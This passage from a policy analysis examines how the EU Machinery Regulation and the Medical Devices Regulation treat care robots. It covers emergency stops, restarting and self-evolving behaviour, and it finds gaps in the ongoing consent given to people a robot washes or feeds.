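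A robot that compensates for a disability may also be a medical device. The Medical Devices Regulation requires manufacturers to control risks to patients. A medical device that is also machinery must meet the machinery rules where those are more specific, so the stop requirements for machinery can apply to it.

These rules may soon change. The Commission proposed reforms in December 2025, and the European Parliament's health committee has largely kept them, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) reports that the full Parliament will vote in December 2026.

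### Operators and people in the danger zone

The Machinery Regulation defines an operator as someone who installs, operates, adjusts, maintains, cleans, repairs or moves a machine. Anyone wholly or partly in a danger zone is an "exposed person". Keith Platt, who directs his robot by voice, is an operator. A woman whose robot washes her on a schedule her daughter set may be only an exposed person, so some of the Regulation's protections may not cover her.

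The Regulation requires a control that brings the machine safely to a complete stop, and stopping must take priority over starting. Most machines also need an emergency stop that people can see clearly and reach quickly. But the text does not specify who must be able to reach it, so a red button on the robot's back might comply even if only an aide could press it.

These provisions also make restarting easier than the specification for the arm-washing robot does. Someone must generally use a control deliberately to restart a machine, but in automatic mode it may restart by itself if this creates no hazard. The provisions don't require the person it is touching to agree again.

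Several provisions come closer to protecting the care recipient. Manufacturers must take account of the psychological stress a machine may cause the people who interact with it, including those who are not its operators. A machine must not change its own settings or rules, even while learning, in ways that could create a hazard. This rule could cover a robot that learned to scrub dangerously fast, but perhaps not one that learned to wash a woman when she was too drowsy to object.

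The most promising provision covers machines with "self-evolving behaviour" that work with some autonomy. Where relevant, these machines must respond to people "adequately and appropriately", for example through words, gestures, facial expressions or body movement. The clause does not list the human signals they must recognise. It also requires them to explain their planned actions to "operators", and since the drafters used a different word there, "people" arguably includes the woman being washed. But the clause is in a section on reducing the operator's discomfort and stress, so a manufacturer could argue for a narrower reading. The manufacturer could also argue that a policy it froze before sale is no longer self-evolving.

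The Regulation gives its clearest right of control to people being lifted. As a general rule, where safety allows, a person in the part of the machine that carries them must have controls for moving up and down. These must override all other controls except the emergency stop, and usually must work only while the person holds them, so that letting go stops the movement. This is close to ongoing consent, at least for someone who can hold a control. The Regulation gives no equivalent control to a person whom a machine is washing, feeding or dressing.
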